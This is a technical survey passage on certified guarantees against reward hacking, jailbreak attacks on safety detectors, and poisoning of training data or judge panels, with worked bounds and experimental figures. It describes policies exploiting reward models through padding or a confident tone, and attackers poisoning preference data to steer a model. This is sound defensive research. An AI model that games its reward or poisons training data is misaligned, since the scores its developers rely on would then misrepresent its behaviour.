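Even without bugs or rounding, the program's method for computing operator norms did not guarantee a ceiling. The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weights and their transpose, and measures how much the layer stretches the result. Any vector it tries gives a stretch no larger than the maximum, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the transpose of a matrix by the matrix itself. It takes the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is never less than the norm, and then undoes the effect of the multiplications by taking further roots. For a layer that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged, the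 true norm is 2:

| Multiplications | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but only the right-hand column contains valid upper bounds on the score. The two methods differ in the same way as testing and a dual bound.

The replacement program is written in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. It calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. It loses little tightness, certifying only 0.02 percentage points fewer outputs on the digit images than the unverified program. Computing the constants took 20 minutes for a classifier of clothing images and hours for the colour photographs. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts and covers only plain ReLU layers without constant terms. Some rounding issues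 remain outside the certification code.

The competition has a related difficulty, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers. They can check a claimed counterexample by running it through the network, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a tool whose proof is refuted this way loses 150. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while networks run in rounded arithmetic, so an input very close to the limit may pass on one computer and fail on another.

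### A box is not a set of equally good texts

A language model converts each word piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Even a correct verifier that could handle a large reward model would prove a bound only over a box of numbers around a good answer's embeddings. Most points in that box correspond to no text, and many good paraphrases lie outside it because they have a different length or word order. The box may also contain an answer that differs in one digit and is wrong. A good scorer should then give the two answers very different scores, so a proof that the score barely changes within the box would show that the scorer barely penalizes the error.

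Suppose the original answer's score exceeds its true reward by at most $\varepsilon$, the score can rise by at most $\Delta$ within the set, and no answer in the set has a lower true reward than the original. Then the gap between score and true reward is at most $\varepsilon+\Delta$ throughout the set. The verifier provides only the bound $\Delta$.

An upper bound over all possible inputs doesn't require choosing a box, but it is rarely useful. If the last step of a reward model maps its score to the range from 0 to 1, the upper bound is automatically 1, and nonsense text might reach it. A useful bound would cover only worthless texts, but describing that set exactly is as hard as writing a correct scorer. Certificates around good answers don't bound the score of nonsense text, because it can lie far from every good answer.

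Some narrower sets do correspond to texts. For example, someone could list acceptable synonyms for each word in a text and, at each position, draw a box around the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. With five synonyms for each of 20 words, the combined box would cover $6^{20}$ texts, or about 3.7 quadrillion. The ceiling on the score would be somewhat loose because the box also contains mixtures of words.

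Another such set contains every continuation of a given solution. Shihab and Afrin point out that if a process reward model scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, adding steps can never raise the score, provided the scores of the earlier steps stay the same. Added steps can, however, raise an average. If four steps average 0.6 and the worst scores 0.2, adding four steps that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.75 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. The guarantee for the minimum holds for any number of added steps and requires no analysis of the network's weights.

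In their tests on competition mathematics problems, edits that made a correct solution wrong raised the average score by up to 0.232 and the minimum by up to 0.020. The minimum could rise because the edits also changed the final answer, and the guarantee covers only adding steps. The guarantee also doesn't help when the reward model gives a high score to every step of a wrong solution.

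## Adding random noise to obtain a guarantee

Verification tools need a reward network's weights, and even the best of them handle only networks much smaller than a large reward model. Randomised smoothing only requires running the network, but it replaces the original scorer with one that adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their scores. A badly wrong score on an isolated input then has little effect on the average, and we can prove a limit on how fast the average can rise as the input changes, whatever the network computes.

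### How far a smoothed score can rise

Let $f$ be a scorer with outputs between 0 and 1, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The smoothed score of an input $x$ is the expected value of $f$ over noisy copies of $x$. Call it $p$. Suppose someone changes the input by a vector of length $B$. The noisy copies of the changed input follow the same bell curve around a different centre, so the density ratio between the two distributions is

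$$w=\exp\!\left(\frac{Bu-B^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $u$ is how far a noisy copy lies from $x$ in the direction of the change. The new smoothed score is $\mathbb E_x[w f]$, where $\mathbb E_x$ averages over noisy copies of the original input.

In the KL and chi-squared duals, the scorer's errors were fixed and we looked for the worst density ratios. Here the density ratios are fixed and we look for the worst scorer. For any number $m\ge0$,

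$$\mathbb E_x[wf]=m\,p+\mathbb E_x[(w-m)f]\;\le\;m\,p+\mathbb E_x[\max(w-m,0)].$$

The two sides are equal if $f$ is 1 wherever $w>m$ and 0 elsewhere. Since $w$ increases with $u$, the worst scorer simply gives a 1 to every copy with $u$ above some cut-off. For its average on the original input to be $p$, the cut-off has to be $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Around the changed input, $u$ has an average of $B$ instead of 0, so the worst scorer's average there is

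$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac B\sigma\right).$$

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. The worst scorer is the most powerful test for telling whether a noisy copy came from the changed input, $p$ is the test's false-alarm rate, and the ceiling is its power. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives the bound similarly and credits it to a 2019 paper on image classifiers by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

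For $p=0.5$ and $B/\sigma=0.5$, the ceiling is $\Phi(0.5)=0.69$. The best choice of $m$ here is 0.88, but $m=1$ also gives a valid ceiling, 0.697. Other cases are:

| Smoothed score $p$ | Ceiling at $B/\sigma=0.5$ | at 1 | at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Whatever the original score, the smoothed score can rise by at most $2\Phi(B/2\sigma)-1$, which is 0.20 at $B/\sigma=0.5$. If the smoothed score was accurate for the original answer and no answer within distance $B$ has a lower true reward, the reward gap within that distance is also at most 0.20.

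Applying the same argument to $1-f$ gives a floor, with a minus sign in front of $B/\sigma$. At $p=0.5$ and $B/\sigma=0.5$, the floor is 0.31. Research on classifiers and agents mostly reports floors, because an attacker there wants to make a good result worse. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves the floor and mentions the ceiling in one sentence. Someone gaming a scorer wants to raise a low score, so the ceiling usually matters more for reward hacking.

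Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so a certificate uses an upper confidence limit on $p$ from a sample of noisy copies. If 100 copies average 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 95% confidence that $p$ is at most 0.62. This raises the ceiling from 0.69 to 0.79, or to 0.72 with 2,000 copies.

### An attacker who adapts during an episode

An attacker has more options when the agent acts over many steps. Kumar and colleagues study an agent that adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before choosing an action. The attacker can shift every observation, as long as the combined length of the shifts (the square root of the sum of their squared lengths) is at most $B$. It also sees the states and actions so far, so it can save its shifts for when they would do the most harm. In the video game Pong, for instance, it could wait until the ball is close to the agent's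 paddle.

The derivation above doesn't cover this attacker. Suppose it shifts the second observation only if the agent's first action suggests that the first noise vector was unlucky. The second shift depends on the first noise vector, so the noisy observations taken together no longer follow a Gaussian distribution around a shifted centre.

The proof shows that adapting gains the attacker nothing in the worst case. An attacker who randomises can do no better than one who always picks the most damaging option, so we can assume that the attacker follows a fixed rule. We then consider the last two steps at which it shifts anything, with its remaining budget going to the later one. Once everything before these steps is known, both shifts are fixed and the noise around them is Gaussian. The worst case then depends only on the combined length of the two shifts, so the attacker does equally well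 by putting all of it into the earlier step. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget back to a single coordinate of the first observation, where the original formula applies.

The theorem covers any yes-or-no outcome of the episode, such as whether the total reward exceeds some threshold. Applying it at every threshold and adding up the results gives a lower bound on the expected total reward.

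The guarantee could also apply to a scorer that watches an agent over many steps. Suppose a scorer judges a robot from camera images with added noise, and passes a certain bad performance 10% of the time. If the robot can tamper with the images by a combined length of $\sigma$, the scorer passes the same performance at most 39% of the time, even if the robot adapts to intermediate scores.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two simple control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley) and two Atari games, Pong and Freeway. They used 10,000 episodes for each certificate. In the pole-balancing task and a single-round version of Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed reward was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under attack. The smoothed agents earned much more under attack than their guaranteed reward. The paper leaves open whether the guarantee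 was loose or the attack too weak.

The method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has scored 21 goals. The bound also covers environments where a single early shift ruins everything that follows, whereas each round of Pong is nearly a fresh start. To disturb each of 21 rounds as much as a single round, an attacker needs shifts with $\sqrt{21}\approx4.6$ times the combined length. A guarantee against those shifts requires 4.6 times as much noise, which is too much for the agent to play well.

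No better formula is possible without further assumptions. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the agent earns its reward exactly when the first noisy coordinate is below a cut-off, and an attack on this game reaches the bound. A better guarantee for Pong would have to use the fact that its rounds are nearly independent.

### Single decisions, whole episodes and changed actions

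Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify an agent's individual decisions as well as its total reward. Their agents use a network that estimates the future reward from each possible action, and pick the action with the highest estimate. The researchers average these estimates over noisy copies of the observation and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. Let $q_1$ be the smoothed estimate for the best action and $q_2$ the one for the runner-up. A shift of length $r$ can lower the first to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-r/\sigma)$ and raise the second to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q_2)+r/\sigma)$. The action can't change until these meet, at

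$$r=\frac\sigma2\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right).$$

For $q_1=0.6$ and $q_2=0.5$, this radius is $0.13\sigma$. The formula uses both the floor and the ceiling. It would work equally well for a judge that compares two answers side by side, where $r$ would be the size of the smallest input change that might reverse the judge's preference. More noise doesn't always increase the radius, because it also brings the two estimates closer together.

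For whole episodes of $H$ steps, Wu and colleagues let the attacker shift every observation by up to $\varepsilon$, so the shifts have a combined length of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. They prove that the $p$-quantile of total reward under attack is at least the $p'$-quantile without an attack, where $p'=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon\sqrt H/\sigma)$. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1\sigma$, the median under attack is at least the 16th percentile without one. Their bound on the average is much weaker. In the same example, it allows the average to fall by 80% of the range of possible rewards, and with 400 steps it gives no guarantee.

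In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object that CROP deals only with attackers who don't adapt. This objection doesn't invalidate the quantile bound, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same formula for an adaptive attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt H$.

If the environment is deterministic, CROP can also search every trajectory an attacker could cause. At each state, it computes how large a shift would have to be before the second-best action becomes possible, then the third-best, and so on. It follows every branch that a shift of size $\varepsilon$ could open. The lowest total reward in the resulting tree is a lower bound on the reward under attack, and the highest would be an upper bound. The tree can grow exponentially with episode length, although pruning and reusing stored results reduce the work.

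Wu and colleagues applied CROP to agents trained by nine methods, on Pong, Freeway, the pole-balancing task and a driving simulator. Over a wide range of attack sizes, the floor from the tree search equalled the reward the agents earned under the strongest attack tried, so no higher floor or more damaging attack was possible. On Pong, however, the search gave non-zero floors only with little noise and small shifts. A suitable $\sigma$ for Pong was between 0.01 and 0.03, while on Freeway it could be as high as 1. Some agents performed equally well under attack but had very different certificates, so testing with the attack alone would not have revealed a possible difference in robustness.

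Mu and colleagues compute a floor with the kind of dual problem used earlier for policies. They treat the attack as a change in the distribution of whole episodes and limit how far the new distribution can diverge from the original. Any values of the dual's two variables give a valid floor, so they choose the values using 1,000 episodes and calculate the floor from 10,000 new ones, at 99% confidence. Reusing the first 1,000 would have made the floor look higher than it is.

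They report higher floors than policy smoothing on the pole-balancing task and Freeway, but the advantage shrinks as the noise increases. The advantage presumably comes from how the two methods handle sampling error and a limited number of thresholds, because it can't come from a tighter worst-case bound. In an environment where the total reward falls steadily as the first noisy coordinate rises, the policy-smoothing formula is exact at every threshold simultaneously, so no valid method that uses only the distribution of total rewards can beat it if that distribution is known.

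The more important extension is to attackers who change the agent's actions instead of its observations. The agent protects itself by sometimes taking an action other than the one it prefers. Suppose it has two actions and takes the less preferred one 10% of the time. If an attacker swaps the agent's preference at one step, any sequence of actions becomes at most nine times as likely, so an accident that normally happens in 1% of episodes happens in at most 9%. With two swaps the limit is 81%, and with three it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. This is another use of the density-ratio cap. Mu and colleagues use a different divergence for this case, which can give better limits, and tested it on the pole-balancing task.

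### Noise for text

Words can't be shifted by small amounts, so smoothing for text uses random replacement. One method hides each token independently with probability $\beta$, and another replaces tokens with random ones. The scorer then averages its scores over many altered copies of the text.

Chen and colleagues compute the bound as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to fill a bag. Each possible damaged text is an item. Its weight is the probability of getting it from the original text, and its value is the probability of getting it from the changed text. The worst scorer corresponds to the selection with a total weight of $p$ and the lowest total value, which can be found by adding items in order of value per unit of weight, starting with the lowest. With Gaussian noise, this procedure also gives the formula with $\Phi$.

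For hidden tokens, the answer is simple. Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. A damaged copy could have come from either text only if all $d$ of those positions are hidden, which happens with probability $\beta^d$. The scorer can behave in any way on the remaining copies, so the smoothed score can change by at most $1-\beta^d$ in either direction:

| Tokens hidden | Left of 100 tokens | Largest change for 1 replaced token | for 2 | for 5 | for 10 |
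|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A strong guarantee therefore requires a scorer that can score a text reliably from a tenth of its words. Random replacement gives at least as strong a guarantee for the same smoothed score, but its advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. If the scorer outputs only 0 or 1, a version of the knapsack problem with indivisible items may give a better bound, but solving it can take exponential time, and Chen and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

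They certified safety detectors, which read a prompt and estimate whether it is harmful. On a standard set of harmful requests, a smoothed detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o was guaranteed to keep its verdict when an attacker replaced up to 2.02 tokens, on average, anywhere in the prompt. When the attacker could change only a padded region at the end, the figure for a detector based on Meta's Llama-3-8B was 6.41 tokens. These guarantees put a lower bound on the detector's estimate of harm. If developers reward a model for text that the detector considers safe, they also put an upper bound on the reward.

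This works because evidence of harm is often spread over many words. It would work badly for a mathematics scorer, which has to separate a correct solution (true reward 1) from a copy with one wrong digit (true reward 0). Hiding 90% of tokens keeps the two smoothed scores within 0.1 of each other, so at least one is wrong by 0.45 or more. The bound covers only replaced tokens, so it doesn't stop a policy from raising its score by writing longer answers.

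### Assuming that exploits are fragile

SmoothLLM, a defence for chat models, makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. Its original guarantee assumes that an attacker's added text always stops working once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models, using attacks generated by a search algorithm and by another language model. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not reach zero.

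They therefore assume only that the attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ when at least $k$ of its characters have changed. A single copy is then harmless with probability at least

$$\alpha=(1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least }k\text{ changes fall in the attacker's text}],$$

and the chance that at least half of the copies are harmless follows from the binomial distribution. In their worked case, the prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker wrote 100, and the defence changes 24. They want the defence to succeed 95% of the time and accept $\varepsilon=0.05$. The curve fitted to measured success rates drops below 5% at $k=6$, and they recommend ten copies. With these numbers $\alpha$ comes to 0.93, and by their own formula three copies would already give 98.6%.

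Such high figures depend on how $\varepsilon$ varies across attacks. The assumption applies to each attack separately, but the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose 5% of attacks survive every change of characters and the other 95% survive none. The average success rate is still 5%, but voting can't stop the attacks that survive, so the defence succeeds at most 95% of the time, however many copies it uses.

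Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who searched for text that survives typing errors would make $\varepsilon$ larger than measured. The guarantee therefore holds only if attacks resemble the ones tested, which makes it much weaker than a bound over every possible change.

For a reward scorer, the analogous defence would grade several randomly misspelt copies of an answer and take the majority verdict. This might stop a policy that had discovered a meaningless string with a high score, but it would not stop one that had learned to pad its answers or sound confident, because misspelling does not remove padding or a confident tone. Policies trained against a reward model commonly learn exploits of this second kind.

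### What the noise costs

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give typical figures for Gaussian smoothing of an image classifier. With $\sigma=0.5$, smoothing certified 70% of the images against changes of length up to 0.14, and 56% were both certified and correctly classified. Each image took 2,000 runs of the network. A change of length 0.14, spread evenly over the 150,000 numbers in such an image, with brightness between 0 and 1, alters each number by less than a tenth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

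The number of runs also limits how large a change anyone can certify. Even if all 2,000 noisy copies of a bad answer score 0, we can be 95% confident only that the smoothed score is below 0.0015. A change of length $3\sigma$ could raise it above 0.5. Certifying larger changes requires more noise, which makes the scorer less accurate.

Training needs only one noisy score per answer. The expected score of a noisy copy is the smoothed score, so a policy trained on these single scores is optimising the smoothed scorer. Thousands of runs are needed only to estimate the smoothed score of a particular answer. The noise must be new each time, and the bound doesn't hold if the policy can resubmit an answer and keep its best score.

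Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the cost by weakening the guarantee. A cheap rule, such as approving an input when the network is confident about one noisy copy, replaces the full certificate. They tune its strictness on a set of ordinary inputs so that, over many future inputs, it approves a prediction that an attacker has changed at most 5% of the time:

| Method | Network runs per image | Images certified | Guarantee holds |
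|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% | for each image |
| Cheap rule alone | 51 | 56.1% | on average |
| Cheap rule, with full smoothing for images it rejects | 829 | 72.4% | on average |

Fifty of the runs in the second row go to choosing the predicted label, so the certificate itself takes only one.

One version of the tuning applies the smoothing formula to the error rate. For the error rate under attack to be at most 5%, the rate on noisy copies of ordinary inputs must be at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-0.14/0.5)=2.7\%$, with a small correction for the size of the tuning set. The guarantee holds on average over possible tuning sets, so the error rate under attack for a particular one can exceed 5%.

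An average guarantee suits a classifier that receives mostly ordinary images, but it protects a reward scorer much less. The guarantee holds only if the inputs, before any tampering, resemble those in the tuning set, but a reward scorer's inputs come from a policy that training shifts towards high-scoring outputs. If the 5% of answers that a scorer wrongly approves also get its highest scores, best-of-10 sampling raises their share of the selected answers to 40%.

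Certificates for individual answers have a milder form of this problem. Each has a small chance of being wrong because its noisy copies were unrepresentative, and choosing the best-looking of ten certificates raises the chance that the chosen one is wrong. Raising the confidence level of each from 95% to 99.5% restores 95% confidence that all ten are correct. By Hoeffding's inequality, this widens the margin for sampling error by only a third.

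## Limits when training data or judges are corrupted

Verification and smoothing limit what an attacker can do to a finished scorer. An attacker may instead alter the training data or control a judge. If the attacker alters the data, the allowed set may contain every dataset that differs from the clean one in at most $K$ records, whatever the altered records contain. If the attacker controls judges, the allowed set may contain every panel in which at most a given share of the judges is corrupt.

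The guarantees for training data compare the result with what clean data would have produced, so if the clean preference data favour long answers, even a perfect defence against poisoning preserves that bias.

### Separate training sets and a vote

In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) certify agents trained on recorded trajectories (offline reinforcement learning). They divide the trajectories into groups, for example 50, train one policy on each group, and let the policies vote on every action. Each trajectory's group is computed from that trajectory alone, so adding or removing one trajectory affects only one policy and at most one vote on each action.

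Suppose 30 policies vote to brake and 20 to accelerate. Each corrupted policy can switch its vote from braking to accelerating, which shrinks the margin of 10 by 2. After five switches the vote is tied at 25 to 25. The agent therefore still brakes after any five additions or removals if ties go to braking, and after any four if ties go to accelerating. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new trajectories may belong to different groups. Under either tie rule, the vote tolerates two replacements. For two actions, the number of changes tolerated is

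$$\bar K=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the loser, and $t$ is 1 if ties go to the loser and 0 otherwise.

This count holds regardless of how similar the policies are or which algorithm trained them. But 50 policies can tolerate at most 25 changes, even when they all agree and no matter how large the dataset is. Splitting the data into more groups raises this limit but leaves less data to train each policy. The same count would apply to 50 reward models that vote on which of two answers is better, if each had its own share of the preference data.

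To compute a lower bound on the total reward, Wu and colleagues adapt CROP's tree search for deterministic environments, branching on every action that $K$ changes to the training data could cause. The bound is valid but can be lower than necessary, because the search includes cases where the attacker corrupts different policies in different states. Real poisoning happens before training, so it corrupts the same policies in every state.

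Decisions made by close votes tolerate few changes, but pooling votes over recent steps can help. In one example with six policies, a 3–3 tie tolerates no changes, while the pooled vote over seven steps is 36 to 6 and tolerates two changes. Pooling worked well in the video game Freeway, where the best action rarely changes from one step to the next. The single-step vote often did better in the game Breakout and a driving simulator.

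### Noise during training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to each training update instead. The technique comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. Let $\mathcal M(D)$ be the random policy that results from training on the clean data $D$, and let $\tilde D$ differ from $D$ in at most $r$ records. For any set $S$ of policies,

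$$\Pr[\mathcal M(\tilde D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in S]+\delta.$$

Apart from the small number $\delta$, this is a cap on the density ratio, applied to trained policies instead of outputs. If total reward lies between 0 and $b$, it follows that

$$e^{-\varepsilon}(J-b\delta)\;\le\;\tilde J\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}J+b\delta,$$

where $J$ and $\tilde J$ are the expected rewards after training on the clean and the altered data. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, an expected reward of 0.6 stays between 0.36 and 0.99. If reward models trained this way gave a worthless answer 0.1 on average, poisoning could raise that average to at most 0.165.

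The method works in random environments and with continuous actions, and it can count altered trajectories or single altered steps. More noise allows more changes but lowers performance. These are the results for one learning algorithm, with the vote among 50 policies for comparison:

| Game | Training | Average score on clean data | Changed trajectories an action tolerates, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
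| Freeway | no noise | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | vote | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | no noise | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | vote | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At similar scores, noisy training tolerated about six times as many changes as voting on Freeway, but only slightly more on Breakout.

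Liu and colleagues certify that total reward falls by less than half when up to 7.17% of trajectories are poisoned on Freeway (about 70 of 976) and up to 2.05% on Breakout (about 75 of 3,648). They give a corresponding figure of 0.008% for voting on Freeway, which is less than one trajectory out of 976. That figure presumably refers to a different dataset, so the percentages are hard to compare. The voting certificate also covered only the first 400 of Freeway's 2,000 steps, because the search tree grows too fast.

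The certified rewards may be too high. The researchers estimated $J$ by training 50 policies and having each play ten games. Their formula for sampling error treats the 500 results as independent, but the ten games played by one policy share the noise from its training. At their confidence level of 99.9%, the margin of error is 9% of the reward range for 500 independent results and 28% for 50. The guarantee also concerns the average over training runs, so a single trained policy can earn less than the certified reward.

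### Flipped preference labels

Developers often fine-tune chat models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who swaps the labels of up to $K$ of the $N$ pairs. They assume a log-linear model, in which each answer has a fixed list of features and its log probability is a weighted sum of those features, up to a normalising constant.

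Let $v$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty, and $p$ the probability the model currently gives to the pair's label. The pair contributes $-\beta(1-p)v$ to the gradient of the training loss. Swapping the label changes this contribution to $\beta p\,v$. The difference, $\beta v$, does not depend on $p$. Developers can therefore compute the largest possible effect of each flip, $s=\beta\|v\|$, before training and without knowing which labels are false.

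The defence, Trim-$K$, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s$. A softer version keeps them at reduced weight. If $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are the effects in descending order, the average gradient under Trim-$K$ differs from that of DPO on clean data by at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

The term with denominator $N$ accounts for the clean information that trimming discards, and the term with denominator $N-K$ accounts for flips among the remaining pairs. If training stays within a bounded region, the bound also limits the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the one trained on clean data.

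However, the limit for Trim-$K$ is never smaller than the equivalent limit for ordinary DPO. Without trimming, $K$ flips can change the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$, and the Trim-$K$ formula already includes this term. Suppose an attacker can flip 100 of 1,000 pairs, and $s$ is 2 for the top 100 pairs and 0.5 for the rest. The limit is 0.20 for ordinary DPO and 0.31 for Trim-$K$. Trimming cuts the part due to flips from 0.20 to 0.06 but adds 0.25 for discarded information. The actual loss may be much smaller, but measuring it would require clean labels. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee does not rank the methods.

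In the main experiments, attackers flipped the labels of 30% of 160,000 pairs. When they flipped the pairs with the largest $s$, the KL divergence from the clean-trained policy was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-$K$. This attack is the best case for Trim-$K$ because Trim-$K$ removes every flipped pair. Against another attack, which aimed to steer the model towards a chosen policy, a penalty on moving the model's parameters gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding Trim-$K$ lowered it only to 0.118. When the attacker flips fewer labels, the defence can do more damage than the attack.

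### How many poisoned preferences an attacker needs

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many preference pairs an attacker must add to bring the learner within a chosen distance of a target policy. Their attacker knows the environment, the learner and the existing data, and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. For DPO, the bounds depend on the amount of existing data and on the squared sizes of the target and reference policies' parameters.

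A short calculation shows where the squares come from. Suppose the attacker supplies all the data, and the learner minimises the DPO loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ on its parameters $\theta$. Let $x_i$ be the log-odds that the final model gives to the label of pair $i$, relative to the reference policy and multiplied by $\beta$. At the minimum, the pull of the data balances the penalty, so

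$$\lambda\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{x_i}{1+e^{x_i}}\;\le\;0.28\,n.$$

The attacker therefore needs at least $3.6\,\lambda\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ pairs. With $\lambda=1$, that is about 360 pairs to move the parameters a distance of 10, and about 1,440 for a distance of 20. A few extreme pairs can't replace many ordinary ones, because a pair stops moving the parameters once the model assigns high probability to its label. Clean pairs that contradict the target increase the number needed. A clean pair with $x=-3$ contributes −2.86 to the sum, and the attacker needs about ten more poisoned pairs to offset it.

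When training uses a separate reward model and a KL penalty, the bounds depend on the strength of the penalty and the gap between the target and reference policies. Nika and colleagues conclude that when the target is far from the reference policy, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference under attack than training with a reward model does. But a lower bound on the number of pairs an attacker needs applies only to that target, and a harmful policy closer to the reference may take fewer.

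These rates hold for a class of idealised learners and don't certify any particular chat model. The vote count is a certificate for a particular set of trained policies, and anyone who has those policies can compute it. Noisy training also produces a number for a given dataset, but that number applies to the training procedure, not to any one policy it produces. The trimming bound covers a particular dataset and training run, but only for log-linear models, whose features are fixed, whereas the features inside a language model usually change during training.

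### Panels of judges

Developers can guard against a bad judge by using several. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of language models whose scores are usually averaged. Suppose four judges give an answer 6, 7, 7 and 8, and a fifth returns 1,000 because of a formatting error. The mean is 205.6 and the median is 7. A larger panel doesn't solve the problem, because a more extreme score can move its mean just as far. Such large shifts require scores outside the scale, though, and if the developer clips every score to between 0 and 10, one judge in five can move the mean by at most 2 points.

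When judges score several attributes, such as correctness and clarity, Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' score vectors. For a single attribute it is the ordinary median. Every judge pulls on this point with the same force at any distance, so a more extreme score gains no influence. If all but a share $a<\tfrac12$ of the judges are within a distance $r$ of the true scores, the geometric median is within

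$$\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-2a}}\;r$$

of them. This is $1.03r$ for $a=0.2$, $1.34r$ for $a=0.4$ and $3.6r$ for $a=0.49$. No method can help if most judges are corrupt, because they can agree on false scores and make the honest judges look like the outliers.

The main theorem estimates the probability that enough judges will be close to the truth. Let $N$ be the number of judges, $\alpha$ the average probability that a judge fails, and $b$ a safety margin smaller than $\tfrac12-\alpha$. If judges err independently and their ordinary errors are sub-Gaussian, the bound holds for $a=\alpha+b$ with probability at least $1-e^{-Nb^2/2}$. The distance $r$ depends on the size of ordinary errors and the number of attributes, and does not shrink as the panel grows. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $b=0.3$, guaranteeing a probability of 95% requires 67 judges. For the three-judge panels used in most of the experiments,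 the theorem can't guarantee a probability above 31%, even if no judge fails.

The experiments used 13 open-weight models and inserted faulty scores artificially. In one test, 30% of the score vectors had each attribute set at random to the minimum or maximum. The error of a three-judge panel was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Without faults, the geometric median was at most 6.4% worse than the mean.

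The most dramatic result is less useful than it looks. When extreme values, mostly off the scale, replaced 40% of scores, the error was 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. But the reference scores run from 0 to 4 on five attributes, so any scores within that range would have had an error below 9. At this failure rate, at least two of the three judges fail on 35% of answers, so corrupt judges are the majority on those answers.

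### When judges make the same mistakes

Judges trained on overlapping data may not err independently. Acharya and colleagues found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges' scores, but this doesn't show that the judges share errors, since perfect judges would also agree. A better test is to record whether each judge's scores fall within a fixed distance of the reference scores, then correlate those results between judges. That correlation was 0.45 to 0.53. Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference scores, which make all the judges look wrong at once.

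If the correlation between judges is $\gamma$, then $N$ judges are equivalent to $N_{\text{eff}} = N/(1+(N-1)\gamma)$ independent ones, which is about 1.5 for three judges and never more than $1/\gamma$. The version of the theorem for correlated judges holds with probability at least $1-1/(b^2N_{\text{eff}})$. Since $b$ is less than one half, this bound is positive only if $N_{\text{eff}}$ is above 4. At the measured correlations, $N_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds 2.2, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a panel of any size.

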